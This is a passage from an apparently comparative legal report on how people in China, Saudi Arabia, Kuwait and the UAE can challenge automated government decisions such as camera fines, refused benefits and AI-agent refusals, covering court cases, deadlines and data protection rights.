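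Reconsideration can deal well with a machine's evidence. Xinmin Weekly (2024) describes a drink-driving case in Putuo in which a breath tester showed 21, against a limit of 20. The driver said he had just eaten bread, and the officer replied that bread contains no alcohol. The driver signed a statement that he had no objection, then went home, bought a tester and some bread, and filmed his own reading going over the limit after he ate it. The reviewers invited him and the police to repeat the experiment, and the bread again pushed the reading over the limit.

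The last route is a lawsuit under the Administrative Litigation Law, normally within six months. The authority has to prove that its decision was lawful. The court can cancel an unlawful decision and, since a 2015 reform, one that is "clearly inappropriate". It can also replace a clearly inappropriate penalty with a different one. But the 2024 law requires people to try reconsideration before suing over an on-the-spot penalty. This requirement probably covers most camera fines, because Yu equates the simplified procedure with the on-the-spot procedure.

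### Machine evidence and personal data

Article 41 of the Administrative Penalty Law, added in 2021, governs evidence from automatic equipment. Li (2023), in *论自动化行政的正当性基础*, finds four conditions in the article's first paragraph. The authority must have a basis in a law or a central government regulation, use the equipment to collect and record the facts of violations, put it through a legal and a technical review, and publish its location. To protect the person in each case, the rest of the article requires officials to check each record before using it as evidence, tell the person promptly and make it easy to object.

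The effect of the human check depends on how seriously officials take it. In *自动化行政中的人工干预机制*, a study of police software, Shi (2022) reports that traffic officers rely heavily on the cameras and usually ignore drivers' explanations or review them only as a formality. The Shanghai traffic police want a 2026 system upgrade to use AI to recognise violations automatically, partly to reduce interference by "human factors". That would make enforcement more even, but it would also give the officers who check the records less reason to look closely.

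Drivers seldom win with excuses. Yu notes that the police search their own records to test some claims, such as what colour the traffic light was. But scholars criticise the police for making drivers prove that someone else copied their number plate, which is nearly impossible. A driver who appealed to the Guangzhou Municipal People's Government (2024) was in a better position because they had a dashboard recording. The police said a camera had recorded the car at a tunnel entrance, and the driver cited the recording to argue that the car had never been there.

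Data protection law offers a separate basis for a challenge. Under Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, organisations that automate decisions must do so transparently and fairly. If a decision significantly affects a person, they can demand an explanation and refuse to accept a decision made only by automated means. Article 33 applies the law to state bodies, subject to some special provisions. In the report *China*, Peking University law professor Wang (2026) notes that none of those provisions concerns automated decisions, and concludes that Article 24 also binds the state, unlike South Korea's equivalent right.

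If Mrs Ratatouille, the invented restaurant owner, were refused her bonus in China, she could therefore demand an explanation under Article 24. She could also request the eligibility criteria under the rules on open government information (Zußner and Wang 2026, *Case 1*).

These rights are weak in practice. *From Brussels Effect to Gravity Assists* (2023), a study of how China adapted the GDPR, found that they were barely in operation and that the regulator had given little or no guidance on them. They are also hard to apply to camera fines. Once an officer has checked the photograph, as Article 41 requires, the police can argue that the decision was not fully automated and that the right to refuse it therefore does not apply. A 200-yuan fine also may not count as a significant effect.

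### The driver and the horn detector

Shanghai bans drivers from sounding their horns inside its Outer Ring Road. To enforce the ban, the police adopted a sonar system that locates the sound of a horn, and roadside cameras then record the vehicle. According to Shine's *Crackdown on horn cacophony*, the first eight devices in one district caught an average of 100 drivers in eight hours.

One of the drivers caught in the city, a man surnamed He, was waiting at a red light when the system recorded him. Ke reports in *Driver told to pull in his horns* that the police fined him 100 yuan and that he signed the papers at a police station seven weeks later. He then sued, claiming that someone had altered the photograph afterwards by adding the oval mark that showed where the sound had come from. Without the mark, the picture showed only a car at a junction.

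The police answered that the system had drawn the mark automatically. The Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court rejected He's appeal because the law allows the police to punish drivers based on monitoring records and the court found the evidence sufficient. Ke calls the case Shanghai's first appeal over an offence detected by electronic surveillance.

Yu describes how judges tested the equipment in a case called *He Kai v Huangpu traffic police*. It appears to be the same dispute, though Yu cites the city's High Court. The two sides argued about the technology, and the judges could not tell who was right. They chose not to bring in an expert and asked three questions that they could answer themselves:

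1. Had the system gone through adequate study and testing before the police put it into use?
2. Did it plainly conflict with logic or science in a way the police could not explain?
3. Had it produced so many objections in use that people could reasonably doubt it?

These are sensible questions for judges without technical training, and they would expose a fraudulent or obviously broken device, but they are much less likely to expose one that usually works. Suppose that the detector caught 100 drivers a day and blamed the wrong car 5 per cent of the time, so that five drivers a day were wrongly caught. Pre-launch tests might well have accepted that error rate, and nothing about it defies logic. It would probably produce few formal objections, since few people will spend days in court over 100 yuan, and some will not remember whether they sounded the horn. The third question therefore treats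 people's reluctance to complain as evidence that the machine works.

Courts also ask the police for fairly little paperwork. In another case Yu cites, the judges accepted a valid calibration certificate and did not require maintenance records. Yu thinks the police should have to produce the latest maintenance record when a driver raises doubts, which would take them little effort. An even better test would have been to sound a horn in the next lane and see which car the system marked, as the Putuo reviewers did.

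### A sign thirty metres too late

A driver named Qin had more success in Chongqing, a city in south-west China, because he did not dispute what the camera had recorded. On 16 June 2018 he turned right at a T-junction that had no sign forbidding it. About 30 metres along the side road, he came to a "no entry" sign on the left and matching road markings. The police fined him 200 yuan and gave him three penalty points. Drivers who reach 12 points have to retrain and retake a test.

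Qin applied for reconsideration to the district public security bureau, which included the traffic police. The bureau upheld the fine because the signs met the national standard. He lost in the local court in 2019. In 2020 the Chongqing Fifth Intermediate People's Court ruled for him, according to China Daily's *Law reinforces supervision of administrative acts* (2025). In 2025 the Supreme People's Court publicised the case as one of seven chosen to mark ten years of the reformed litigation law.

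Accounts of the reasoning differ on whether the signs followed the standard. China Daily says that they did not. 金 (2025), in the People's Daily, says that they did, but that the judges also required a reasonable layout. If a junction has no sign against turning right, drivers will assume that they may turn and that the road beyond is open. The second version makes the case more useful to other drivers, because under it the police cannot win merely by showing that they followed the technical rules.

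The judges also used the camera's records against the police. In less than two years it had caught 5,814 vehicles doing what Qin did, about eight a day, and the judges took this as proof that the layout was at fault. The figure would be stronger alongside the number of cars that passed correctly, because eight a day on a busy road might not point to a bad layout. But this was a side road leading to a primary school, and together with the missing sign the figure is persuasive.

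Besides ruling on Qin's fine, the court sent the traffic authorities a non-binding recommendation, and they then improved the signs throughout the area. The recommendation did not help the other drivers, whose fines would have totaled about 1.16 million yuan if each paid 200. Most of them had run out of time to sue by 2020.

A camera on an expressway in Foshan, in southern China, recorded more than 620,000 violations in about a year, or around 1,700 a day, some 200 times the Chongqing rate. If the police had fined every driver 200 yuan, the total would have been about 124 million yuan. Online complaints made the camera a national scandal in 2021, without any court ruling like Qin's. The Foshan drivers could have made the same argument as Qin, but each would have had to make it separately.

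Officials could find such junctions without a lawsuit, since they hold the counts, but their response depends on how they judge a camera's performance. An evaluation of Shanghai's 2025 spending on traffic cameras, published by the city's finance bureau, rated the enforcement performance of 178 sites on minor roads as poor. If that rating reflects how few violations the cameras recorded, a badly signed junction would score well.

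### Has anyone sued over an automated decision?

Wang writes that no citizen has yet sued the Chinese government over an automated administrative decision. The plaintiffs He and Qin did sue over penalties that began with a machine, so Wang's claim holds only if those penalties don't count as automated decisions. Li's account supports Wang because it treats the penalty as the decision of the officer who reviews the camera evidence. On that view, He and Qin were challenging the police's judgement, as they could have done if an officer had been at the roadside.

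The view fits less well when a platform issues the penalty, which Yu calls an "automated administrative penalty". Drivers have challenged such penalties in court. In 2018 the Chengdu Intermediate People's Court upheld one that a driver had accepted through the police's WeChat service, because its screens had set out the facts, the law and the right to object and sue. Other drivers have complained that no officer signed their decisions. Some reviewers and judges found this unlawful, others dismissed it as a minor flaw, and others accepted the electronic seal as sufficient.

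If a driver prints the violation from the website and sues before the police have issued a penalty, the court will usually refuse the case. The Supreme People's Court's (2018) interpretation of the litigation law excludes preparatory steps and acts with no legal effect outside the agency from judicial review. Some drivers therefore pay to obtain a decision they can challenge, and Yu cites a ruling that payment does not waive the right to sue. Robodebt recipients who had no formal decision to challenge faced a harsher version of this obstacle.

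Shi's cases are harder to reconcile with Wang's claim, because in them the software settled the result:

- In *Lu Yafang v Shanghai traffic police* (2018), the police system automatically listed a car for scrapping after its owner had missed three inspection periods. A third party had been unlawfully holding the car, which the program did not take into account.
- In Zhuhai, local law set a fine of 200 to 500 yuan for leaving a car in the way after an accident. The provincial platform fixed it at 500, and officers could not issue a penalty without the platform.
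- The national traffic system would not let officers print an inspection sticker for a car with unpaid fines, although the law does not allow them to impose that condition. Local police repeatedly lost in court, and sometimes could not obey the judgment because the system still blocked them.
- A woman in Yunnan named Wang Li found herself on the police register of drug users after someone misused her identity. The local police deleted the entry, but other databases had already copied it. She lost her driving licence and could not get a residence permit. The police asked their superiors three times to correct the record, without success.

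In each case an official could see the problem but had no power to override the program, much like the aged-care assessors in Australia. The courts make this worse by treating the local police as the defendant when a higher authority controls the software. Shi proposes making the body that designs and runs the system the defendant instead, which would have been the obvious remedy for the inspection stickers.

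The people in Shi's cases therefore did sue over automated decisions. Wang's statement is more plausible if it means that nobody has used Article 24 against a public authority. The cases that Yu and Shi cite largely predate the 2021 data law, and the parties relied on ordinary traffic and procedural rules. A newer suit could easily go unnoticed, since Chinese courts now publish fewer judgments.

### Red codes in Henan

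During the pandemic, local governments hired companies, including Alibaba and Tencent, to build health-code systems. Each person's phone showed a QR code in green, yellow or red according to their estimated risk of infection, and for most people software assigned the colour. A red code could stop a person from travelling or entering a building.

In spring 2022 several rural banks in Henan province froze their customers' deposits. Some depositors set out for Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to demand their money, and in June their health codes turned red although they posed no known risk of infection. Wang describes this as an arbitrary use of the system that kept people from joining protests.

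After an outcry online, Zhengzhou's discipline inspection commission, a Communist Party body that investigates officials, announced on 22 June that 1,317 depositors had received red codes. Of these, 446 had scanned a venue code in the city. The other 871 were outside the city and had scanned a Zhengzhou code sent to them. The commission punished five officials. Feng Xianbin, a deputy head of the city's political and legal affairs commission who worked on the epidemic response, was removed from office. Zhang Linlin, head of the city's Communist Youth League, was demoted. The other three received lesser sanctions.

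Wang writes that only a few low-ranking officials were demoted, which left the impression that the data protection law was more or less powerless against the state. Feng was fairly senior within the city, but the punishments went no further. The law favours internal discipline, since it leaves superiors or regulators to correct a state body that breaks its rules and to sanction the staff responsible.

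Here officials had overridden the software, which had not made a mistake, to impose red codes on people with a grievance. A red code came without a written decision, a name or a reason, and looked the same as the other colour-coded restrictions of the time. The litigation law allows suits over limits on personal freedom, so a depositor could in principle have asked a court to declare the red code unlawful. But the discipline commission dealt only with the officials, and none of the 1,317 depositors was a party to its case.

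## Saudi Arabia and Kuwait: administrative courts and what they may not review

Kuwait, like China, hears administrative cases within its ordinary courts, in an administrative circuit of the court of first instance. Saudi Arabia has a separate administrative judiciary, the Board of Grievances. In both Gulf countries, legislators have barred judges from reviewing some subjects, and the law contains little about decisions that no official made.

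### A court that reports to the King

The Board's current statute dates from 2007 and replaced one from 1982. In the English text published by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, Article 1 describes the Board as an independent judicial body "reporting directly to the King". The Board has three levels of courts. Administrative courts hear cases first, usually in panels of three judges. The administrative courts of appeal can re-examine the facts and accept new evidence. The High Administrative Court in Riyadh deals mainly with errors of law, and a panel that wants to depart from one of the court's precedents must send the case to the full bench.

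The Board's judges have the same legal guarantees as other Saudi judges and do not answer to the ministries whose decisions they review. A seven-member council supervises their careers. Under the statute's 2007 text, at least six of the seven are appointed by royal order, either to the council itself or to an office that carries a seat on it. The Board is therefore separate from the ministries but not from the King, who also appoints the ministers. In December 2026 the cabinet amended the statute to add an assistant president for executive matters and to change how the Board's leaders are appointed, according to *استحداث منصب مساعد رئيس ديوان المظالم* (2026), a report on the Saudi news site أخبار 24.

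The Board issued 244,200 judgments and other judicial decisions in the Islamic year 1447, which ended in June 2026, and أخبار 24's *244 ألف قرار وحكم قضائي عن ديوان المظالم في 1447ه* reports a 38 per cent increase over the previous year. The total does not show how many claimants won. Al-Majed's (2024) doctoral thesis, *A Legal Comparative Critique of the Saudi Arabian Board of Grievances System*, attributes the earlier growth in claims to rising public confidence in the Board's independence. It adds that many of the claims are weak, and that the resulting delays deter people with good ones.

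### What the judges may not review

Article 14 of the 2007 statute bars the Board's courts from reviewing "sovereign acts", judgments that other courts give within their own jurisdiction, and the decisions of the two councils that supervise judges. The statute does not define a sovereign act. A refused benefit would hardly count as one, but the government might argue that an entry ban based on a security watch list does. If the judges accepted that argument, nobody would examine how the software had picked the person.

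Quasi-judicial committees are bodies within the executive that settle disputes much as a court would. Article 13 expressly lets the Board's courts annul their decisions, although writers often list these committees alongside acts of sovereignty as limits on the Board. *Scope of Jurisdiction of the Saudi Board of Grievances in Considering the Cancellation Action* (2022) argues that some final decisions are nevertheless immune from challenge in practice. For instance, the statute that governs a particular committee may send appeals to another body. A person who has lost before a committee therefore needs to read that committee's own rules as well as the Board's.

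Kuwait's exclusions affect more people. The 1981 decree-law that created the administrative circuit excluded nationality and the residence and deportation of foreigners from its jurisdiction. Foreigners make up most of Kuwait's population, so a program that refused to renew residence permits could leave a very large number of people unable to seek annulment.

### A refused benefit and its deadlines

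Suppose a Saudi mother applies for a cash benefit such as the Citizen's Account, a monthly payment for lower- and middle-income households. Software checks her application against government registers, finds a business she closed last year, counts income from it and refuses the application. She sees the refusal on her phone on 1 March.

She cannot go straight to court. Under the Bureau of Experts at the Council of Ministers' *Law of Procedure before the Board of Grievances* (2013), she must first file a grievance with the agency that refused her. If she uses all the time the law allows, the dates are:

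| Step | Time allowed | Last day |
|---|---|---|
| Grievance to the agency | 60 days from learning of the refusal | 30 April |
| The agency's answer | 60 days from the grievance | 29 June |
| Lawsuit in the administrative court | 60 days from the rejection, or from the end of the agency's time | 28 August |
| Appeal | 30 days from receiving the judgment | depends on the court |

If the agency does not reply to her grievance within 60 days, she can sue. The 2007 statute also treats a wrongful failure to decide as a decision in its own right. But even if she files her grievance on the first day, she still has to wait two months to sue if the agency never replies.

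These general deadlines apply unless another law sets different ones. Benefit programmes may also have their own objection forms, and the Citizen's Account takes objections online. Such an objection goes to the agency that made the decision, so it should count as the grievance. Relying on that would be unwise if the programme allows more than 60 days to object, because an applicant who used the extra time might be too late to go to court. She should also keep dated copies of everything. Her claim has to state when she learned of the refusal, when she filed the grievance and what came of it, and if the court's registry finds something missing, she has 30 days to supply it.

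Al-Majed argues that the compulsory grievance has no basis in Islamic law and mainly serves the agencies. For an error like this one, however, it may be the most useful step. An official can look up the closed business in minutes, and an agency that rejects a grievance must give reasons, so the mother may learn which record counted against her. If the agency stays silent, she gets no reasons, and the only legal consequence is that she can sue.

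Filing a lawsuit does not suspend the decision. The court can suspend it on request if enforcement would do irreversible harm, and in urgent cases it can consider suspension while the grievance period is still running. Suspension would help a family whose existing payments the program had stopped, but it would do little for a new applicant, since suspending a refusal does not by itself start payments.

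### What she can argue

The Board's courts apply Sharia, as stated in the Quran and the Sunnah (the example and sayings of the Prophet), and state laws that do not conflict with it. They would decide a dispute like the mother's mainly under the programme's own regulations. The statute lists the grounds for annulment common in the Gulf, such as lack of power and abuse of power, as well as a defect in the decision's cause.

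The "cause" of a decision is the factual or legal situation that led the authority to take it. Cause is the mother's best argument, because she can show that the business no longer exists without explaining how the program went wrong. The Board's courts examine facts in this way. In a case that الشبراوي and آل عمر reported in the newspaper Okaz, a university suspended a student for two semesters for disrespect, based on a complaint he had made about a lecturer. The administrative court of appeal in the Makkah region read the complaint, found that it did not support the accusation, and annulled the suspension because it lacked a cause.

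That judgment makes Al-Majed's main criticism look somewhat too strong. Al-Majed argues that, because the statute lists the grounds, judges can intervene only where a law or regulation expressly makes the decision unlawful. The ground of missing cause gives them more room than that. The criticism is stronger when a program correctly applies regulations that produce an arbitrary result. Danielle Johnson won her Universal Credit case in Britain because the court found the minister's inaction irrational, but the Saudi list does not include irrationality. A Saudi claimant in her position would have to present the argument as abuse of power, or show that the regulation conflicts with a higher law or with Sharia.

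Court procedure partly helps a claimant who cannot see the program. The court can investigate on its own initiative and appoint experts, and it may not rely on a document that one party has not seen. An agency that bases its defence on the program's output must therefore show the claimant that output. The procedural law does not expressly require the agency to disclose the program's rules, but a judge who wanted to understand the output could presumably ask for them.

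If she wins, the court cancels the refusal and the agency has to decide again. Others refused for the same reason would benefit only indirectly. Only "the persons concerned" may bring an annulment action. Al-Majed describes this as a requirement of direct or personal interest and criticises it for shutting out people with sound objections. An organisation like Civio or an activist like SQ Masood would probably not be allowed to bring a case.

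If the mother misses the deadlines, she can still take the slower route of claiming compensation. People have ten years to claim compensation for an official decision and need not file a grievance first. Al-Majed thinks the Saudi ten-year periods are far too long, because they encourage weak claims and leave agencies unable to plan. But the long period helps people harmed by software, who may learn of the error only years later. The agency also has some protection, because a higher court reviews any compensation judgment against it, even if it does not appeal.

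### Few signs of judgments on software

No Saudi judgment whose outcome depended on the use of software seems to have attracted public attention, whether about benefits, the labour market or traffic, though with so many rulings a year one may well exist. Khalid Ibrahim Mohamed (2024), in *القرارات الإدارية المؤتمته وفقاً لأحكام ديوان المظالم السعودي*, a study of automated decisions under the Board's case law, asks whether special or ordinary rules govern these decisions in Saudi Arabia. This suggests that judges had not settled the question. Mohamed wants both legislation and judicial principles, arguing that AI does not fully account for the personal circumstances of a case.

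Two developments in 2026 bear only slightly on this. عكاظ (Okaz) reported that the Board had issued principles for its own use of AI, but these govern the Board's systems and staff, not how judges review another agency's program. In December the Board published its first collection of High Administrative Court principles on administrative penalties. The collection's subjects include communications, space and technology, according to *ديوان المظالم يطلق أول مدونة قضائية متخصصة* (2026), a report in the business newspaper الاقتصادية. People fined after electronic monitoring can now look up how the court has treated penalties, but the collection does not cover refused benefits.

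Another change could make small cases harder to pursue. *ديوان المظالم يستطلع الآراء حول تعديل اللائحة التنفيذية لنظام المرافعات* (الاقتصادية, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Board consulted on when people can appeal judgments in minor suits. A refused monthly payment might well count as minor. If the final rules restrict appeals, a wrong first judgment about a program could stand even if thousands of people had received the same refusal.

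### Contracts without people, but perhaps not decisions

The mother's argument about the closed business would work equally well against an official, but Fatima Abdulmohsen (2025), in *المعاملة الإلكترونية الإدارية*, examines an objection that applies only to software. Abdulmohsen, who teaches public law at Kuwait University, compared the electronic-transactions laws of Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Oman, Bahrain, Qatar and Kuwait. Governments passed these laws mainly to make electronic contracts and signatures as valid as paper ones.

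All six laws allow official business in electronic form. Kuwait and Oman expressly let the government issue decisions and licences electronically, while Saudi Arabia and Bahrain let each public body choose whether to opt in. All six also allow a program to conclude a contract with another program or a person, with no human involved on the program's side. Abdulmohsen considers the contract rules general enough to cover government contracts.

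A contract needs two parties to agree, however, whereas a government body can refuse a benefit on its own. Five of the laws mention only contracts in their provisions on automation. Article 8 of Kuwait's 2014 law also begins with contracts, but then says that a system and a person may complete a "legal act", provided that the person knows or should know that the system will do so. Abdulmohsen thinks this wider term could include an administrative decision.

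That reading is possible but strained. The article describes something that happens "between" a system and a person, which suits an agreement better than an order. If a Kuwaiti court accepted the reading, it ought to accept the condition as well. An automated decision would then be valid only if the person knew, or should have known, that a program would take it. A Kuwaiti refused without warning that software was involved could rely on that condition. It would be one of the few cases in which failing to tell people about software affected the decision itself.

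### The missing author

In the Gulf systems, as in France, a decision is lawful only if it comes from the person or body the law empowers to make it. A claimant can check this from the signature when an official signs a refusal, but no such person has acted when a program refuses an application by itself. Abdulmohsen argues that legislators would have to recognise programs as able to decide and specify which ones. They have not done so, so it is open to doubt whether automated decisions in the Gulf meet this requirement.

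Electronic notices create a related problem even when an official made the decision. In Abdulmohsen's example, an official rejects a licence application made through a government app, and the applicant receives an unsigned message. If the official lacked the necessary authority, the applicant cannot find out and may lose the chance to challenge the decision. An official's email address is not enough proof either, because passwords leak. Abdulmohsen reports that Kuwait requires electronic signatures from people who use public services but that its officials generally do not sign what they send. Legal scholars and courts treat an unsigned written decision as worthless, so the missing signatures cast doubt on decisions sent to Kuwaitis through Sahel, the government's app.

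Abdulmohsen's solution is to automate only "declaratory" decisions. These confirm a right that the law has already created, so the authority has no choice to make and automation replaces no human judgement. The main example is the annual pay increment of Kuwaiti civil servants, a fixed sum due every year. The proposal resembles the German and South Korean limit on full automation, but so far it is only a scholar's proposal.

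Abdulmohsen imagines a program that withholds the increment if the employee's record shows a disciplinary penalty, but the provision that the article quotes withholds it from employees whose final report rates them "weak". Another rule may connect the two. If not, the program would refuse the increment each year to people who were entitled to it, until somebody compared the program with the regulation.

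### Would the argument win a case?

The Saudi statute lists lack of power first among its grounds. A claimant can prove it without examining the program, as with a breach of the German or Korean limit, and the notice itself may suggest that no authorised official took the decision. French judges treat lack of power as a matter of public order, which they must raise even if the claimant does not. Saudi procedure has a similar rule for public-order grounds in the High Administrative Court, so a claimant who overlooked the argument might still benefit from it if the judges there also treat lack of power as a public-order ground.

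The agency has a good answer where the law gives the power to a ministry or agency as a whole, as many laws do, and not to a particular official. It can then say that it took the decision itself, using a program that its head had approved. Courts elsewhere usually attribute automated decisions to the authority that runs the program. The challenger's argument is strongest where the law names an official and no document shows that this person delegated the power.

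The compulsory grievance may also repair the defect. If an authorised official reads the mother's grievance and rejects it with reasons, the agency can argue that a competent person has now decided. An agency that ignores the grievance has no such defence, so the mother's challenge may be more likely to succeed.

It probably works least well for the decisions that Abdulmohsen would automate. French courts generally disregard a lack of power when the law left the authority no choice, because a competent official would have had to reach the same result. Abdulmohsen reasons similarly about form, arguing that a decision issued on paper when the law required electronic writing should stand, since the outcome would have been the same. A Gulf judge who followed this approach would ask whether the mother met the conditions, and the case would again depend on the closed business.

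Where the law does leave a choice, the defect should lead to annulment, but how much annulment helps depends on what the program did. If it imposed a fine, annulment removes the fine, and it may be too late for the authority to impose another. If it refused a benefit, an official can sign the same refusal the next day. Someone who has been refused should therefore always argue the facts too, and use the missing author as a secondary argument.

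Legislators could remove the defect with a single article, and Abdulmohsen urges them to expressly permit automated decisions. Kuwait could do this quickly, because the emir has legislated by decree since suspending parliament in 2024. Abdulmohsen also recommends requiring officials to sign the decisions they send through government apps. That requirement would be of more lasting use to claimants, because the notice would show whether an official had decided their case.

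## The United Arab Emirates: government by AI agents and the routes of appeal

Abdulmohsen's question, whether a program may issue an official decision at all, is most pressing in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), where the federal government plans to run half its services and operations on AI agents. These are programs that carry out a series of steps towards a goal by themselves, such as checking records, choosing an action and completing a transaction. The UAE is a federation of seven emirates, and emirates such as Dubai and Abu Dhabi have their own governments, AI programmes and courts.

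### The plan and its timetable

Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the UAE's prime minister and the ruler of Dubai, announced the plan at a Cabinet meeting in April 2026. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* sets out the aim of moving 50 per cent of federal sectors, services and operations to AI agents within two years, for "autonomous execution and decision-making". It does not explain how officials will count the 50 per cent. They could presumably reach it by converting either many small internal tasks or a few services that millions of people use, and the effects on the public would be very different.

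On 18 May the Cabinet approved the first list of services for conversion, according to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*. The list covers services for citizens, residents, businesses and the general public. The minister or head of each ministry or agency leads a team that carries out the conversion and sets targets for it.

Middle East AI News' *UAE launches 90-day agentic AI sprint across 50 federal entities* describes the next step, in June, when each body got 90 days for a "full" service launch. In that time, each body chooses a service, designs how it will work and draws up the first steps for building it, so the 90 days end with a plan rather than a launched service. Most of the ten priority areas were internal, such as procurement, human resources and audit.

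The strategic workstream, which started in August, concerns how the government makes policy and has little to do with individual applicants. The news agency ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026) reports that the workstream has seven pillars, including strategy, foresight and government performance, and that more than 100 officials attended its first workshop. Middle East AI News reported that a ministerial council cleared the whole project in September to move from ranking services to launching agents.

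The Cabinet approved a full strategy on 25 November, together with FedAI, a shared platform on which federal bodies will build and run their agents. *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026) lists targets that include cutting the time for government operations by at least half and improving the quality and accuracy of outputs by 90 per cent. The accuracy target is hard to interpret without a starting figure. If it means 90 per cent fewer errors, a service that wrongly refuses 20,000 people a year would still wrongly refuse 2,000.

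### What is already running

The government launched its first four agents on 20 May, and Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat* describes all of them as tools for staff. One helps purchasing teams, one handles IT problems, and one finds information for employees who answer the public. The fourth checks data for tax audits and comes closest to affecting a particular person or business, because its findings could lead an auditor to demand more tax. The government does not describe any of the four as deciding applications.

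The Ministry of Finance also uses generative AI in its call centre. The ministry reports in *Ministry of Finance integrates generative AI into call centre* that the centre resolved 97.11 per cent of enquiries at first contact in the first half of 2026, against a target of 90 per cent. That figure does not measure whether callers got correct answers.

The wider public will encounter the programme through Mira, a personal assistant for government services that the prime minister unveiled on 23 November but that is not yet available. Saseendran (2026), in *UAE launches mira, AI assistant for government services; available from March 2027*, reports that it will begin with residency, identity documents, passports, education and health care, and that the government wants every service on it by the end of 2027. The prime minister said in Al Bayan's *محمد بن راشد يعتمد الشكل الجديد لخدمات حكومة الإمارات*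 (2026) that Mira will carry out transactions as well as answer questions. Al Bayan reported that two days after the unveiling, the Cabinet told all federal bodies to connect their services to Mira on set timetables. A headline in the newspaper Al-Ittihad called it the "unified and exclusive" platform for government services.

These announcements do not make clear whether Mira, or an agent behind it, may refuse an application without an official's involvement. A refusal by an agent is therefore still hypothetical, but the law that would apply to it already exists.

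### Objecting to a refusal

Suppose a woman in Sharjah asks Mira to renew her residence permit. An agent wrongly finds that her employer's trade licence has expired, because one register does not yet show its renewal, and refuses her request on 1 April 2027. Under the data policies that the Cabinet approved with the plan, digital records are the official source of core data, and public bodies are to collect data once and share it. People will not have to supply the same document repeatedly, but errors like this one are more likely to spread, because a wrong entry can reach every service that relies on it.

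Anis (2025), in *Administrative & Public Law*, sets out the general rules for federal decisions as they stood in October 2025. The woman has 60 days from learning of the refusal, until 31 May, to bring an annulment action. If she files a grievance with the authority before then, the authority has 60 days to send a reasoned reply. Silence counts as a rejection, and either kind of rejection gives her another 60 days to sue. If both sides use all their time, the authority has until 30 July to reply and she has until 28 September to sue.

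These periods are the same as in Saudi Arabia, but in the UAE the grievance is optional unless a particular law requires it. Some laws require it, and some send the complaint to a special committee. Tax disputes, for example, have their own procedure, which matters because one of the first AI agents works on tax audits.

The woman should file a grievance even if it is optional, since it could reveal or correct the outdated entry, as it could for the Saudi mother. However, the rule as Anis describes it does not require a person to write the reply. If another AI agent handled the grievance and read the same register, she would probably get the same answer.

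### What a court could do

The Federal Supreme Court recognises grounds for annulment much like those elsewhere in the Gulf. As in the Saudi example, the woman's best argument is that the reason for the decision was defective, because the licence had not expired. Her secondary argument is that the decision had no human author.

UAE courts define an administrative decision as an official expression of a public authority's intention. The agent's decision should meet this definition, since the authority intended the agent to settle applications. The government might still argue that there was no decision to annul because a program has no intention, as an Australian court reasoned about a computer-generated letter in *Pintarich*. A more realistic obstacle is that courts do not usually review preliminary steps. If Mira merely tells her that she seems not to meet the conditions, and she goes no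 further, she may have nothing to challenge. She should insist on submitting the application and getting a formal refusal.

The remedies are fairly strong. A court can cancel the decision, award compensation, suspend a decision that would do irreparable harm, and order the authority to perform a legal duty. If the law entitles an applicant to renewal once she meets the conditions, such an order could get her the permit, whereas Korean and Saudi courts generally send the case back to the authority.

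But Anis estimates that even a simple case takes six to 12 months. A lawsuit filed on 28 September 2027 would end between March and September 2028, around the time the government's two-year period ends. Someone who needs the permit to work could lose her job long before the case ends.

Hadef & Partners' *Challenging Administrative Decisions of Government in the Courts*, an older note by a UAE law firm, suggests why people seldom sue. Judges developed the rules on when a decision is invalid, and no statute sets them out. Judges also allow officials wide discretion and presume that they act for the public benefit. A claimant therefore needs an experienced lawyer, and few people will pay for one over an ordinary permit or fine.

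As in Saudi Arabia, only someone with a direct and personal interest can sue, and a court can review a general regulation only when someone challenges a decision based on it. If the outdated register had caused 3,000 refusals, a ruling in the woman's favor would cancel only hers.

She could prove her case more easily if she could see which records the agent consulted. Courts tend to ask the authority for documents that the claimant cannot get, and a log of the agent's steps would be an obvious one to request. Outside court, under a 2017 government guide, people can ask federal bodies for information and should receive an answer within 15 working days. The guide's exemptions include trade secrets, intellectual property and contractual rights. *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government* (Faisal, 2026) lists Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Google Cloud among the first 17 partners in FedAI,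 so an authority could easily invoke these exemptions for a supplier's model.

### Which court

Only the federal courts can hear claims against the federal government. A case starts in the Federal Court of First Instance and can go to the Federal Court of Appeal and then, on points of law, to the Federal Supreme Court. All three sit in Abu Dhabi. The rule is a matter of public order, so the parties cannot agree to use another court. Disputes with an emirate's own departments go to the courts that serve that emirate.

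The division will become more important as the emirates build agents too. The National's *Dubai launches agentic AI accelerator to transform public-facing government services* (2026) reports that Dubai will assess hundreds of possible uses across 33 of its public bodies. Mira is meant to spare people from having to remember which authority provides a service, but a person who wants to sue has to know which authority made the decision. If a federal agent relies on a Dubai department's record, or a Dubai agent relies on a federal one, the message on her phone may not make this clear. A claimant who chose the wrong court could lose weeks of her 60 days, so every refusal should name the authority that issued it.

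### The Federal Supreme Court on "final" decisions

Legislators could try to keep disputes about AI agents out of court by declaring the agents' decisions final, but a ruling of 7 August 2024 makes that much harder. The UAE's medical liability law bars challenges to a senior medical committee's decisions before any authority. After the committee found a gross medical error, someone sued to annul its report, and two lower courts dismissed the case.

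The Federal Supreme Court overturned those judgments and annulled the report, according to an article on the legal site Mondaq about Appeal No. 696 of 2024. The court held that the constitution gives every person the right to challenge a final administrative decision in court, and that no law may exempt such decisions from review. Hadef & Partners note that the guarantee covers foreigners as well as citizens, which is essential in a country where most residents are foreign.

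The ruling gives the woman in Sharjah a good argument if a regulation calls an agent's decision final. But UAE courts are not bound by precedent, so another court could in theory decide differently, though Mondaq calls the judgment highly persuasive. Courts also still refuse to review acts of sovereignty. Anis's examples are defence, the armed forces and foreign affairs, not residence permits, but government lawyers might argue that a refusal based on a security check is also an act of sovereignty. Even so, her position looks better than that of a foreigner in Kuwait, where legislation expressly excludes residence cases.

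### A data protection right that excludes the government

The right that would most help someone contesting an automated decision is in the federal data protection law, Decree-Law No. 45 of 2021. Article 18 lets people object to decisions that result from automated processing and have legal consequences for them or affect them seriously. If they ask, the organisation must have a person review the decision. There are exceptions, for instance where the person affected has consented in advance or another law requires the processing.

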